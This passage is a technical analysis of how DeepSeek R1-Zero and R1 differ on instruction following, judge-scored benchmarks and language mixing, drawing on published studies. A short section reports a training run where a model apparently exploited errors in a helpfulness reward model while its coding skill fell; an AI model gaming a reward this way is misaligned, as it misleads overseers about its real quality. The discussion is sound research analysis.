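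The second estimate, from Dev1 to Dev2, is close to zero. The IF-Eval score rose from 71.7% to 72.0%, a difference of fewer than two of the 541 prompts. By comparison, R1-Zero passed about 65 fewer prompts than V3-Base.

Chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If each score is a set of independent passes and failures, the standard error of the difference between two models is

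$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{541}}$$

which is about 3.0 points for V3-Base and R1-Zero and 2.7 points for Dev1 and Dev2. These figures are probably too large, since all the models answered the same prompts. A fall of 12.0 points is four standard errors, and the two estimates differ from each other by about three. The calculation doesn't cover the luck of a single training run.

If reinforcement learning for correct answers generally weakened instruction following, Dev2 should have lost some of it as well. Its shorter run may be one reason it didn't. All of R1's training took about 40% of R1-Zero's time, so if the loss were proportional to computing time, Dev2 would have lost at most 4.8 points. The measured change of +0.3 is a little under two standard errors from that, so a slow decline looks unlikely but remains possible.

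R1-Zero's lower score may instead come simply from reasoning before it answers. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 14 models on the IF-Eval prompts with and without a request to reason first, and 13 of them followed instructions less well when they reasoned, with no training between the two conditions. R1-Zero writes a chain of thought before every answer, while V3-Base may have answered directly. Dev1 and Dev2 both reason at length, so any such effect would lower both scores and cancel out of the comparison between them. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning lowered R1-Zero's score indirectly, by making it reason first.

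The cold-start data may also have given Dev1 a habit strong enough to persist through later training. Those few thousand examples were solutions to reasoning problems and didn't emphasize bullet points or word counts, yet Dev1 scored 13.1 points above V3-Base on IF-Eval. *DeepSeek-R1* credits R1's IF-Eval result to instruction-following data in the later stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That data may well explain the rise from the low seventies to 83.3%, but it can't explain Dev1's gain, because Dev1 wasn't trained on it. Much of what V3-Base lacked was probably the more basic habit of answering the request, putting a complete reply where it belongs, and stopping.

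### How did the base model score 58.6%?

The 12.0-point fall is only as reliable as the base model's score, and DeepSeek does not explain how it prompted V3-Base on this test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how DeepSeek obtained most of the other base scores. Six of the eight V3-Base results in DeepSeek's later comparison are identical to figures in that report, including those for MMLU (87.1), a test of general knowledge, and C-Eval (90.1), a Chinese equivalent. DeepSeek produced those six with three to five worked examples in the prompt. For some of them, it took the option the model rated most probable instead of having the model write an answer.

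IF-Eval cannot work that way, because its program checks a written response. DeepSeek ran IF-Eval only on chat models for the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so the 58.6% is a new measurement. Its prompt could have been the bare request, R1-Zero's template, a chat format or a set of examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, evaluations follow each benchmark's original protocol by default, which would mean the bare request. But Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base often continues a bare question instead of answering it, and 58.6% is a high score for a model that does that. DeepSeek's chat model from May 2024, V2-0506, scored 57.7%.

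Some passes may be accidental, since a rambling continuation can easily stay under 487 words or avoid a forbidden word. DeepSeek may also have used a prompt that drew out the base model's best behaviour. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports no scores for base models before training, on the grounds that such models have no chat template.

An error in the base score would change the split but not the total. If *b* is what V3-Base would have scored under the same conditions as R1-Zero, the fall during reinforcement learning is *b* − 46.6 and the gain from fine-tuning is 78.1 − *b*, which add up to 31.5 points. If *b* were 46.6, there would be no fall, and fine-tuning would account for all 31.5 points. If DeepSeek used a bare prompt and V3-Base often failed to answer, *b* could be higher than 58.6 and the true fall larger than 12.0. Testing the public weights of V3-Base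 and R1-Zero with the same prompt template would settle the split.

### Evidence from other models

Rewarding correct answers does not always lower a model's IF-Eval score. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format. They report that the benefits carried over to IF-Eval, which was not part of the training. They also observed that base models follow instructions weakly at first and often fail to stop. This may explain the gain, because a model that learns to answer and then stop will pass more of the prompts even if it gets no better at following specific instructions, such as avoiding commas.

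This result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that reinforcement learning damages instruction following, but it does not contradict the fall in R1-Zero's IF-Eval score. Zeng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems per model, and one model's mathematics score tripled within 80 iterations, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's IF-Eval score may have risen early, as the model learned to answer, and then fallen over thousands of steps in which nothing rewarded following users' formatting requests. DeepSeek reports no IF-Eval scores from partway through training.

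Starting from a model that already follows instructions gives a result much closer to Dev2's. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, before and after GRPO training for reasoning with tools. Its IF-Eval score fell from 62.4% to 59.8%, which is within the range of chance for 541 prompts, and its score on a benchmark of more complex instructions fell by 1.4 points. The same training sharply increased tool hallucination, in which a model calls tools that do not exist or do not suit the task. A flat IF-Eval score, including Dev2's, therefore does not show that a model's other dispositions stayed the same.

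The reward seems to matter more than whether training starts from a base model. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, researchers used reinforcement learning on three base models and rewarded them for meeting checkable instructions. The models scored between 70.4% and 88.2% on IF-Eval, and chat versions of the same models scored between 74.5% and 92.2% after the same training. So reinforcement learning alone, without example responses, can make a base model good at this test if the model is rewarded for following instructions. R1-Zero was instead rewarded for giving a correct answer and using a pair of tags.

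Fine-tuning can lower the score too. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) compares chat models with reasoning models made from them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and 78.7% after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0%. Other researchers fine-tuned it on reasoning examples to make s1-32B, which scored 58.0%.

The Llama result suggests another way to read the 19.5-point gain from fine-tuning. Dev3 learned from the same 800,000 samples as the fine-tuned Llama model and scored almost the same, 78.1%, although Dev3's base model started at 58.6% and Llama at 90.4%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that imitation pulls a model towards the level of instruction following in the examples, wherever it started. If so, the 19.5 points measure how far V3-Base was below the level of the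 data, and training on the same data would have lowered a better starting model's score by several points.

Given this evidence, the 12.0-point fall is a poor measure of the general effect of outcome reinforcement learning. It probably reflects some real loss in R1-Zero, since the rewards did nothing to preserve instruction following, and reasoning before answering tends to hurt it. But reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks left IF-Eval scores roughly unchanged where a model had already learned to reply like an assistant. The safer conclusion is that R1-Zero did not acquire a disposition it was never rewarded for.

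### What the judges saw

R1-Zero's deficit is even larger on the tests of answer quality, where R1 leads it by 62.9 points on AlpacaEval and 38.7 on ArenaHard. Without scores for V3-Base, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made R1-Zero's answers better or worse. Scores again change little from Dev1 to Dev2, rising 5.7 points on AlpacaEval and falling 3.8 on ArenaHard. These small changes in opposite directions support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning has a limited effect on benchmarks of user preference.

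R1-Zero's own scores are a problem because the judge saw only the final summary of each response. DeepSeek withheld the chain of thought to stop the judge from favouring long responses. R1's final summary is a worked explanation for the reader, but R1-Zero's "only provided the final answer", according to *DeepSeek-R1*, so DeepSeek had to write new summaries when it turned R1-Zero's solutions into cold-start data. ArenaHard's judge is instructed to look for missing information that would have been useful. If a user asks how to fix a database query and R1-Zero works through the problem in its chain of thought but answers with one line of code, the judge sees only that line.

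The remark about bare answers concerns reasoning problems, and DeepSeek does not describe R1-Zero's summaries on other prompts. If the prompt asks for a poem, the final answer is presumably the poem. Bare answers should therefore distort the scores most on the coding and mathematics prompts that ArenaHard favours. Yet R1-Zero trails Dev1 by similar amounts on both tests, 23.4 points on ArenaHard and 25.4 on AlpacaEval. Either its summaries are thin on ordinary questions too, or its answers are worse for reasons that have little to do with format. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because R1-Zero had no training on writing or general questions.

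An experiment could isolate the effect of presentation on R1-Zero's ArenaHard score. For the cold-start data, DeepSeek wrote a prompt for turning a chain of thought into a clear solution without adding any reasoning. Researchers could apply that prompt to R1-Zero's ArenaHard responses and give the rewritten summaries to the same judge. Any improvement would be due to presentation. DeepSeek published the prompt and R1-Zero's weights but did not report the results of such an experiment.

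Format may also affect IF-Eval. DeepSeek does not specify which part of each response its program checked. The program must have skipped R1's chain of thought, because a model that reasons for thousands of words could hardly score 83.3% on a test that bans commas and caps word counts. R1-Zero wraps its answer in an additional pair of tags. If DeepSeek left those tags in, R1-Zero would fail every instruction to put the whole response in quotation marks or end on an exact phrase. A bare answer would also fail a minimum word count, but that would be a real failure to do what the user asked.

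### The helpfulness reward

The last stage of R1's training contributed only 5.2 points of its 36.7-point gain over R1-Zero on IF-Eval, but 25.5 of 62.9 on AlpacaEval and 16.7 of 38.7 on ArenaHard, the two tests scored by a judge. Dev3, the checkpoint before that stage, trailed the chat assistant DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests. R1 was well ahead of DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard but still 2.8 points behind on IF-Eval. The last stage made answers much more appealing to a judge but only slightly better at following instructions, probably because of its reward for helpfulness.

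To build the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected user questions that did not call for reasoning, each with two candidate responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times, with the responses in random order because AI judges tend to favour a particular position. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept a pair only if the difference in score exceeded 1. If a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 2, a pair with four slight preferences for the same response would have been dropped. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model could not just learn to prefer longer responses. This left 66,000 pairs.

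The reward model has the same architecture as R1, with an added output that gives a single number. DeepSeek trained it with a pairwise loss, which in its usual form is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where *r* is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score pulls ahead, so the model learns to rank responses as DeepSeek-V3 did. No human preferences enter at this point, except through whatever DeepSeek-V3 had learned of them.

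DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge the pairs in the reward data with ArenaHard's own instructions. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same text for the reward data and the benchmark, including the five possible verdicts. Some of the 16.7-point gain on ArenaHard may therefore come from a better fit to those instructions. The larger gain on AlpacaEval, which has a different and much shorter judging prompt, shows that the improvement was not specific to one set of instructions, though it could still be specific to AI judges.

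People evidently liked R1's answers too. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model from Google, in a ranking based on human votes and adjusted for length and formatting. The ranking doesn't include Dev3, so it can't show how much of R1's popularity came from the last stage of training.

### When the reward kept rising

DeepSeek set its 400-step limit because of reward hacking. As evidence, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a training run in which the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces declined. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic errors in the reward model, which a model under training can exploit with responses that people would not prefer.

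Under GRPO, a reward for pleasant answers could make a model worse at programming. The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, which DeepSeek intended to avoid interfering with the reasoning. But the advantage still applies to the whole response, so if responses with brief or careless reasoning end in likeable summaries, training makes that kind of reasoning more common. The reward model's training pairs contained no reasoning questions, so it had little basis for giving a low score to a summary that rested on bad reasoning.

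DeepSeek has stronger evidence that the training harmed the model's programming than that the model hacked the reward. The falling Codeforces score shows the loss of programming skill, but showing that highly rewarded answers were bad would require human ratings of those answers at several points in the run. The model might have become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at code, which would be a trade-off between two useful abilities rather than reward hacking.

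The released R1's scores show no such damage. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 at Dev3 to 2,029 over the last stage. But without a checkpoint from step 1,300, nobody can tell whether the 400 steps with preference rewards reversed part of an earlier gain.

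## Mixing of English and Chinese

Language mixing is the only fault of R1-Zero for which DeepSeek designed a dedicated reward. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the model "occasionally" mixed English and Chinese. It suggests that this may be because the base model's training text is mostly in those two languages and no reward encouraged the model to keep to one of them. The paper gives no rate, so "occasionally" could mean one response in fifty or one in four, and none of DeepSeek's benchmarks measures language mixing.

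Bilingual training text makes mixing possible but doesn't fully explain it, because DeepSeek-V3, the chat assistant, comes from the same bilingual base model and rarely mixes languages. The effect of reinforcement learning is still unclear. It may have created the habit, in which case V3-Base should hardly mix at all. It may have amplified a habit left over from pretraining, in which case R1-Zero should mix more than V3-Base. Or it may merely have failed to remove a habit that fine-tuning on single-language examples would have removed, in which case R1-Zero should mix about as much as V3-Base, and a fine-tuned model should mix less.

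### The language consistency reward

In both of R1's reinforcement learning stages, DeepSeek used this reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the chain of thought that are in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

If the question is in Chinese and 50 of the 1,000 words in the chain of thought are English, the language reward is 0.95. DeepSeek adds this to the other rewards, so if accuracy and format are each worth 1, a correct response with this much English scores 2.95. A wrong response entirely in Chinese scores 2. A correct response can never score below 2, even if its reasoning contains no Chinese, so the model cannot raise its reward by giving up a correct answer to keep its reasoning in Chinese.

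Because GRPO compares responses within a group, the language reward has a much stronger effect on some questions than on others. If all 16 responses to an easy question are correct and 4 of them contain 5% English, the responses differ in reward only because of language. The 4 mixed responses then have an advantage of −1.73 and the other 12 have +0.58, the same as if the 4 were wrong and the 12 were right. On a harder question with 4 correct responses, 2 of them mixed, the mixed correct responses have an advantage of 1.67 and the unmixed ones 1.79, so training reinforces both almost equally. The reward should therefore discourage mixing mainly on questions the model has already mastered.

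It did not eliminate mixing from R1's training. DeepSeek still had to filter mixed-language reasoning out of Dev2's responses. During the last stage, its researchers again saw frequent mixing, particularly when the training prompts were in more than one language.

### DeepSeek's ablation

DeepSeek measured the language reward's effect with an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one component to see what changes. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the smaller models DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning data, rather than R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this model using reinforcement learning both with and without the reward. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable in the two runs, and the run with the reward did slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding performance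 because people find single-language reasoning easier to read.

DeepSeek describes the 7-billion-parameter model as using R1's cold-start data, although elsewhere *DeepSeek-R1* lists the 800,000 samples as the training data for all its small models. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of both datasets, so the model tended to stay in one language before reinforcement learning and lost some of that tendency during it. Reinforcement learning therefore increased language mixing rather than merely failing to remove it.

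Still, the fall in language consistency does not prove that mixing languages helped the model score higher. Consistency started near 100% and had little room to rise, so even random drift would tend to lower it. DeepSeek could have tested this by training a third copy with random rewards. If consistency had fallen just as fast in that copy, rewarding correct answers would not have been the cause.

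The ablation is also only weak evidence that keeping to one language harms reasoning in general. The loss was slight, appeared only in coding, and was measured in one pair of runs on a model about a hundredth the size of R1-Zero.

### Counting the switches

The best measurements of R1-Zero's mixing come from outside DeepSeek. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the 500 competition-style mathematics questions in MATH-500, in both English and Chinese. They removed formulas, digits and symbols from the responses, since these belong to neither language, and then looked for runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters. They ignored single letters, function names such as "sin", and short strings of capitals, which usually name points in a diagram. They counted each change from one language to the other as a switch,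 so a Chinese sentence that uses the English word "undefined" and then continues in Chinese has two.

The results below are for the Chinese prompts. Alibaba makes the Qwen and QwQ models, and the two QwQ models are its reasoning models.

| Model | Responses with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
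| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6% | 2.46 | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |

On the English prompts, R1-Zero and R1 never switched languages, and even QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6% of responses. Almost all the mixing in these tests was therefore English appearing in Chinese reasoning.

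R1-Zero switched languages in far fewer responses than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account suggests. The gap of 16.2 percentage points is more than six standard errors on 500 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain it. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens outside Chinese, 0.82% compared with 0.38% for R1 (last column).

R1-Zero and R1 seem to mix languages in different ways. Among responses with at least one switch, R1-Zero averaged about 2 switches and R1 about 16. If every switch into English is followed by a return to Chinese, the published averages imply that R1-Zero's English passages were more than 100 tokens long and R1's about 5. R1 apparently inserted English words or short phrases into Chinese text, while R1-Zero occasionally changed language for a whole passage. The estimate for R1-Zero is rough because a response written entirely in English contains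 no switches but adds many English tokens. Four such responses out of 500 could account for R1-Zero's entire 0.82% share of English tokens.

The language reward would also have penalized R1's short insertions only slightly. On average, about 1.4% of the tokens in its mixed responses were not Chinese, which would lower the reward by roughly 0.014, while a wrong answer would lower it by a full point.

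### Why R1-Zero's rate came out low

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts DeepSeek's and suggest that the reason may be greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that at each of 2,000 steps the model chooses between a Chinese word and an English one, and gives the English word a probability of 1 in 2,000. At a temperature of 1, 63% of responses would contain some English. The share would fall to about 0.6% at a temperature of 0.6, which DeepSeek used for its benchmarks, and to zero under greedy decoding.

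DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero at a temperature of 1 during training and when collecting responses for the cold-start data, so its researchers would have seen many language switches that never appear under greedy decoding. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns against using greedy decoding to evaluate models with long reasoning, because it increases repetition and makes results vary a lot between checkpoints.

But Li and colleagues also decoded R1 greedily, so their explanation works only if greedy decoding hid more of R1-Zero's language switches than of R1's. This could happen if an English token was usually the second most likely for R1-Zero but sometimes the most likely for R1. Nobody has published the switching rates under sampling that would test this.

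The MATH-500 questions may also have been too easy to elicit much mixing. R1-Zero solves 95.9% of them, and its responses averaged under 2,000 tokens. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages slightly more often per token in longer responses, so R1-Zero may have mixed more on the olympiad problems in its training than on MATH-500.

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports another outside test of R1-Zero, on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, where the model used about 11,000 tokens per task. The testers found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in its text, though they note that other users had confirmed DeepSeek's reports of language mixing. They did not count language switches, so their impression can't be compared directly with the rates on MATH-500.

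R1's count of language switches may have been raised by the way it ends its responses, with a written-out solution where R1-Zero gives only the answer. Li and colleagues looked for switches in the full response, and the extra text gives R1 more opportunities to use an English surname or a heading such as "Final Answer".

R1 probably also learned to mix by imitation. The two distilled models in the table had no reinforcement learning, yet they mixed in 21.2% and 23.6% of responses, not far below R1's 27.1%. They came from different base models, but both were fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek also used for Dev3. DeepSeek's filter may have removed obvious mixing while letting isolated English words through. If so, most of R1's mixing came from its fine-tuning data, and its last round of reinforcement learning changed the rate by only a few points.

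### The case that reinforcement learning causes mixing

Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero should isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the result runs against Li and colleagues' thesis. The share of responses with a language switch fell from 32.2% in V3-Base to 10.9% in R1-Zero, and the number of switches per problem fell from 9.95 to 0.21. Taken at face value, these figures mean that reinforcement learning removed most of the mixing.

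Li and colleagues excluded V3-Base because it often produced irrelevant text and failed to stop. This was reasonable, since a base model might solve a Chinese problem and then continue into an unrelated English web page, adding a language switch to the count that has nothing to do with reasoning. But V3-Base was also the only baseline for measuring how R1-Zero changed. They could have preserved the comparison by cutting off each response after its first answer.

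Li and colleagues base their argument instead on Alibaba's models and a much smaller open one. In the Qwen family, the share of responses that mixed languages fell from 14.8% in the base model to 8.8% in the chat model, then rose to 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview. This fits the idea that conventional fine-tuning suppresses mixing and reinforcement learning brings it out. But the QwQ models also went through other kinds of training, and Alibaba has not released versions that separate the stages. The later QwQ-32B mixed languages in 29.2% of responses, which they think may reflect an added language constraint. They call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary for this reason.

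The small model, Tina-Open-RS1, is more useful because checkpoints exist from throughout its training. Its developers made it by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO. Li and colleagues gave the checkpoints English problems from MATH-500 and compared the scores of mixed-language and single-language responses.

| Training step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, single-language |
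|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

One proposed explanation is that mixed responses to a question at first tend to score above the group's average, so GRPO makes mixing more common, whether or not switching languages itself helped. Mixed responses might be longer, for example, and succeed because of their length. Once every response in the group is mixed, GRPO has no single-language response to favour, so mixing may persist even if it is no longer useful.

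This mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint probably covers 64 responses. In that case, the first gap in scores is between groups of 16 and 48 responses and could easily be due to chance. Mixed responses also scored higher at the next three checkpoints, though. Single-language responses scored higher at step 1,200, but there would have been only nine of them.

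The starting rate is also puzzling, because a quarter of this model's responses to English problems mixed languages before its GRPO training began, whereas the larger distilled models never mixed languages on English prompts. A model that small may have weaker control over which language it uses. Either way, it started from fine-tuned weights, so it is a poor stand-in for V3-Base.

### Whether mixing helps

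The proposed mechanism works only if mixed responses are correct more often, and the simplest reason would be that mixing helps. Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking all English words while it worked on Chinese prompts. The restriction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination.

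The Gaokao result suggests that models benefit from access to the better language for a problem more than from switching itself. Gaokao-style questions appear mostly in Chinese in a model's training text, so moving into English loses an advantage. The result also weakens an objection that Li and colleagues raise themselves, that blocking words might hurt a model whatever the language. If blocking did much general damage, the Gaokao score should have fallen too.

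Li and colleagues compared responses with and without a language switch at particular points, using both natural and forced switches. In the Gaokao training set, most switches (1,427 of 1,859) did not affect whether the answer was correct, while 260 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 172 did the reverse. When the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or hurt and used it to steer the model, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. Switching at the right moment can therefore improve accuracy, but the model is poor at choosing those moments on its own.

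Language switches can be useful, useless or harmful. In their examples, QwQ-32B-Preview often used an English technical term where the Chinese equivalent was longer or more ambiguous. It also inserted stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language entirely when stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem. A model can therefore mix languages more on hard problems even if mixing isn't why it solves them.

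Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, also distinguished between kinds of mixing, analysing more than 80,000 reasoning traces in several languages. Correct answers were more common when English dominated the reasoning, when the model used the right words after switching, and when the languages were more evenly balanced. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, though not significantly in an initial set of 7,000 traces. These are correlations, but they give no reason to expect outcome rewards to favour scattered English words like R1's.

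### Language drift in other training runs

Later experiments that tracked language throughout reinforcement learning found that the effect depends heavily on the model and the prompt language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems translated into five languages, with rewards for correct answers. OLMo 2 had learned mostly from English text, and the share of Chinese words in its responses to Chinese prompts fell from 75.8% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 59.8%. The Llama and Qwen models, which had more multilingual training, stayed above 92% Chinese.

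The same Llama model did switch to English when the prompts were in Ukrainian. The share of its words in Ukrainian fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, and its accuracy rose by 17.1 points. The researchers conclude that training pushes a model towards the language in which it already reasons best. The Llama model happens to write some responses in English during training, and GRPO reinforces them because they are right more often. This push is much weaker for a model that is about equally good at mathematics in Chinese and English.

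Harder problems and more random sampling increased the drift. After 2,000 steps on school problems, 94.0% of the Qwen model's words were still in Korean, but only 14.5% were when the training included harder problems. With Llama, 81.2% of the words were still in Ukrainian when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8. R1-Zero trained on hard problems at a temperature of 1, so both conditions made drift more likely. But V3-Base was strong in Chinese as well as English, which should have made drift less likely.

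A language consistency reward modelled on DeepSeek's kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy improved noticeably less than it did without the reward. The reward reduced accuracy much less in DeepSeek's own ablation. One would expect this difference if models lose more accuracy when kept to a language they reason badly in.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a related weakness in the finished R1, which may reason and even reply in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the base model may reason better in its two main languages. A model can evidently learn to change language on harder problems from pretraining and imitation, without reinforcement learning on its own weights. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the released version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model used in DeepSeek's ablation. On easy Bengali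 problems, 97.9% of its thinking was consistent with the prompt's language. On problems of medium difficulty, consistency dropped to 1.6%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%.

An artificial example shows that reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in even when the reward doesn't score language. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to answer one set of questions correctly when it reasoned in English and to refuse them when it reasoned in Chinese. They reversed the pattern for a second set, then ran reinforcement learning on that set alone, so the model earned the reward only when it reasoned in Chinese. The model shifted towards Chinese on both sets, so the habit spread even to questions where it led the model to refuse. However, the researchers built the link between language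 and reward into the model, and the experiment can't show whether R1-Zero's training contained such a link.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always erode a model's language habits. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. The original models had not done so in any of 1,000 test responses. They then trained one of the fine-tuned models with rewards for correct answers and none for language, and 98.2% of its reasoning still matched the language of the question. This fits the proposed mechanism, because when nearly every response in a group is in Greek, GRPO rarely compares Greek responses with English ones. Fine-tuning can therefore protect a habit by making the alternatives rare in later training.

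Some developers now make the language requirement stricter than DeepSeek did. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning, instead of adding it. If a correct answer is worth 1 and only 10% of the reasoning is in the right language, multiplying the two gives 0.1, whereas DeepSeek's sum would be 1.1. Both CantoneseLLM v2 models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese. The larger one ended within 1.2 points of its earlier benchmark average, so a strict language reward need not hurt performance much.

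### Created, amplified or left in place

Reinforcement learning almost certainly did not create language mixing from nothing. Qwen2.5-32B mixed in 14.8% of its Chinese responses after pretraining alone, and V3-Base did so in 32.2%. Even if most of V3-Base's switches came from rambling, it could clearly produce both languages within one response, which is enough for GRPO to reinforce.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify language mixing. In DeepSeek's ablation, the small model's checkpoints and the runs in Ukrainian, a model moves away from the prompt's language when the reward doesn't depend on language. But the clearest cases involve a model that reasons much better in English than in the prompt's language. For R1-Zero, amplification remains a guess, since the one published comparison with V3-Base shows a decline in mixing.

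The data partly fit the idea that reinforcement learning merely failed to remove the base model's habit of mixing languages. The share of tokens outside Chinese was 2.53% in V3-Base, 0.82% in R1-Zero and 0.08% in the chat model DeepSeek-V3, so by this measure R1-Zero kept more of the mixing than the conventionally fine-tuned model did. But the share of responses with any switch was 10.9% for R1-Zero and 8.4% for DeepSeek-V3, a difference that is not statistically significant. R1-Zero may have lost most of the base model's switches as a side effect of learning to answer the question and stop, without any direct pressure on language.

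Most likely, R1-Zero inherited the habit of mixing languages from V3-Base, and its rewards never penalized it. The rewards may also have strengthened the habit on hard problems, where one language gave better results. Testing this would require sampling both models at a temperature of 1 on the same easy and hard problems and ignoring everything after the first answer. If R1-Zero mixed languages more than V3-Base on the hard problems, reinforcement learning would have amplified the habit. Nobody has published this comparison.

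## Readability and voice of the reasoning

DeepSeek names poor readability, along with language mixing, as a main fault of R1-Zero, but it neither defined nor measured readability. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two examples of unreadable responses, those that mix languages and those that lack markdown formatting to highlight the answer. Missing markdown is a mild fault, since a reader can often follow an argument without headings.

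People may call a model's output readable because they can follow the chain of thought, because the final summary explains the answer, or because the text sounds like a person thinking. These qualities don't always go together. For example, a mathematician may easily follow terse algebra that doesn't sound like a person thinking, and a chatty monologue can be hard to follow. DeepSeek changed all three qualities at once when it made R1's cold-start data.

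### How DeepSeek edited R1-Zero's reasoning

The supplement describes the procedure:

1. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning prompts and sampled several R1-Zero responses to each, at a temperature of 1.0.
2. It kept responses with a correct final answer, using algebra software to compare mathematical expressions. Simple rules removed responses that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
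3. Human annotators rewrote some of the remaining chains of thought in a more natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek used these rewritten examples in a prompt that told a language model to rewrite more responses in the same way.
5. DeepSeek-V3 translated reasoning into the language of the question where necessary and wrote a new final summary.
6. Annotators checked the model's rewrites.

R1's style of reasoning on mathematics and code therefore began as R1-Zero's, with the least readable attempts removed and the rest reworded. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also describes R1-Zero's filtered and corrected reasoning as one of several sources of the cold-start data. In its January account, DeepSeek says it also explored showing a model a long worked example and asking a model directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification. DeepSeek does not say how much of the final data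 came from each source.

The filter alone could have changed the style considerably. If only one in ten of R1-Zero's correct responses were readable, ten correct responses to a question would include at least one readable one 65% of the time. DeepSeek could then have built a readable dataset from a model that seldom wrote readably. R1-Zero's poor readability is a disposition in the sense that the model tended to write that way, although it evidently could produce text that passed the filter.

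DeepSeek's researchers have given conflicting accounts of whether the editing helped performance. In January they wrote that designing the data with "human priors", meaning people's ideas of what good reasoning looks like, gave better performance than R1-Zero's. In the later supplement, they suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of those priors. The benchmark scores don't clearly support either view, because neither model is consistently ahead and their training differed in many other ways.

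### "We" and "I"

According to the supplement, R1-Zero tends to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 uses "I" more often. DeepSeek wrote the cold-start reasoning in the first person to suit users. For example, its reasoning for adding 5 and 4 begins "I need to add the numbers".

"We" is the usual pronoun in textbooks and written proofs, so R1-Zero probably learned it from V3-Base's pretraining text. The accuracy reward provided little incentive to change it, because swapping pronouns doesn't change the answer. DeepSeek doesn't report how often any of the models uses either pronoun, so reinforcement learning may still have shifted R1-Zero's usage somewhat. The editing, however, is a documented source of R1's preference for "I".

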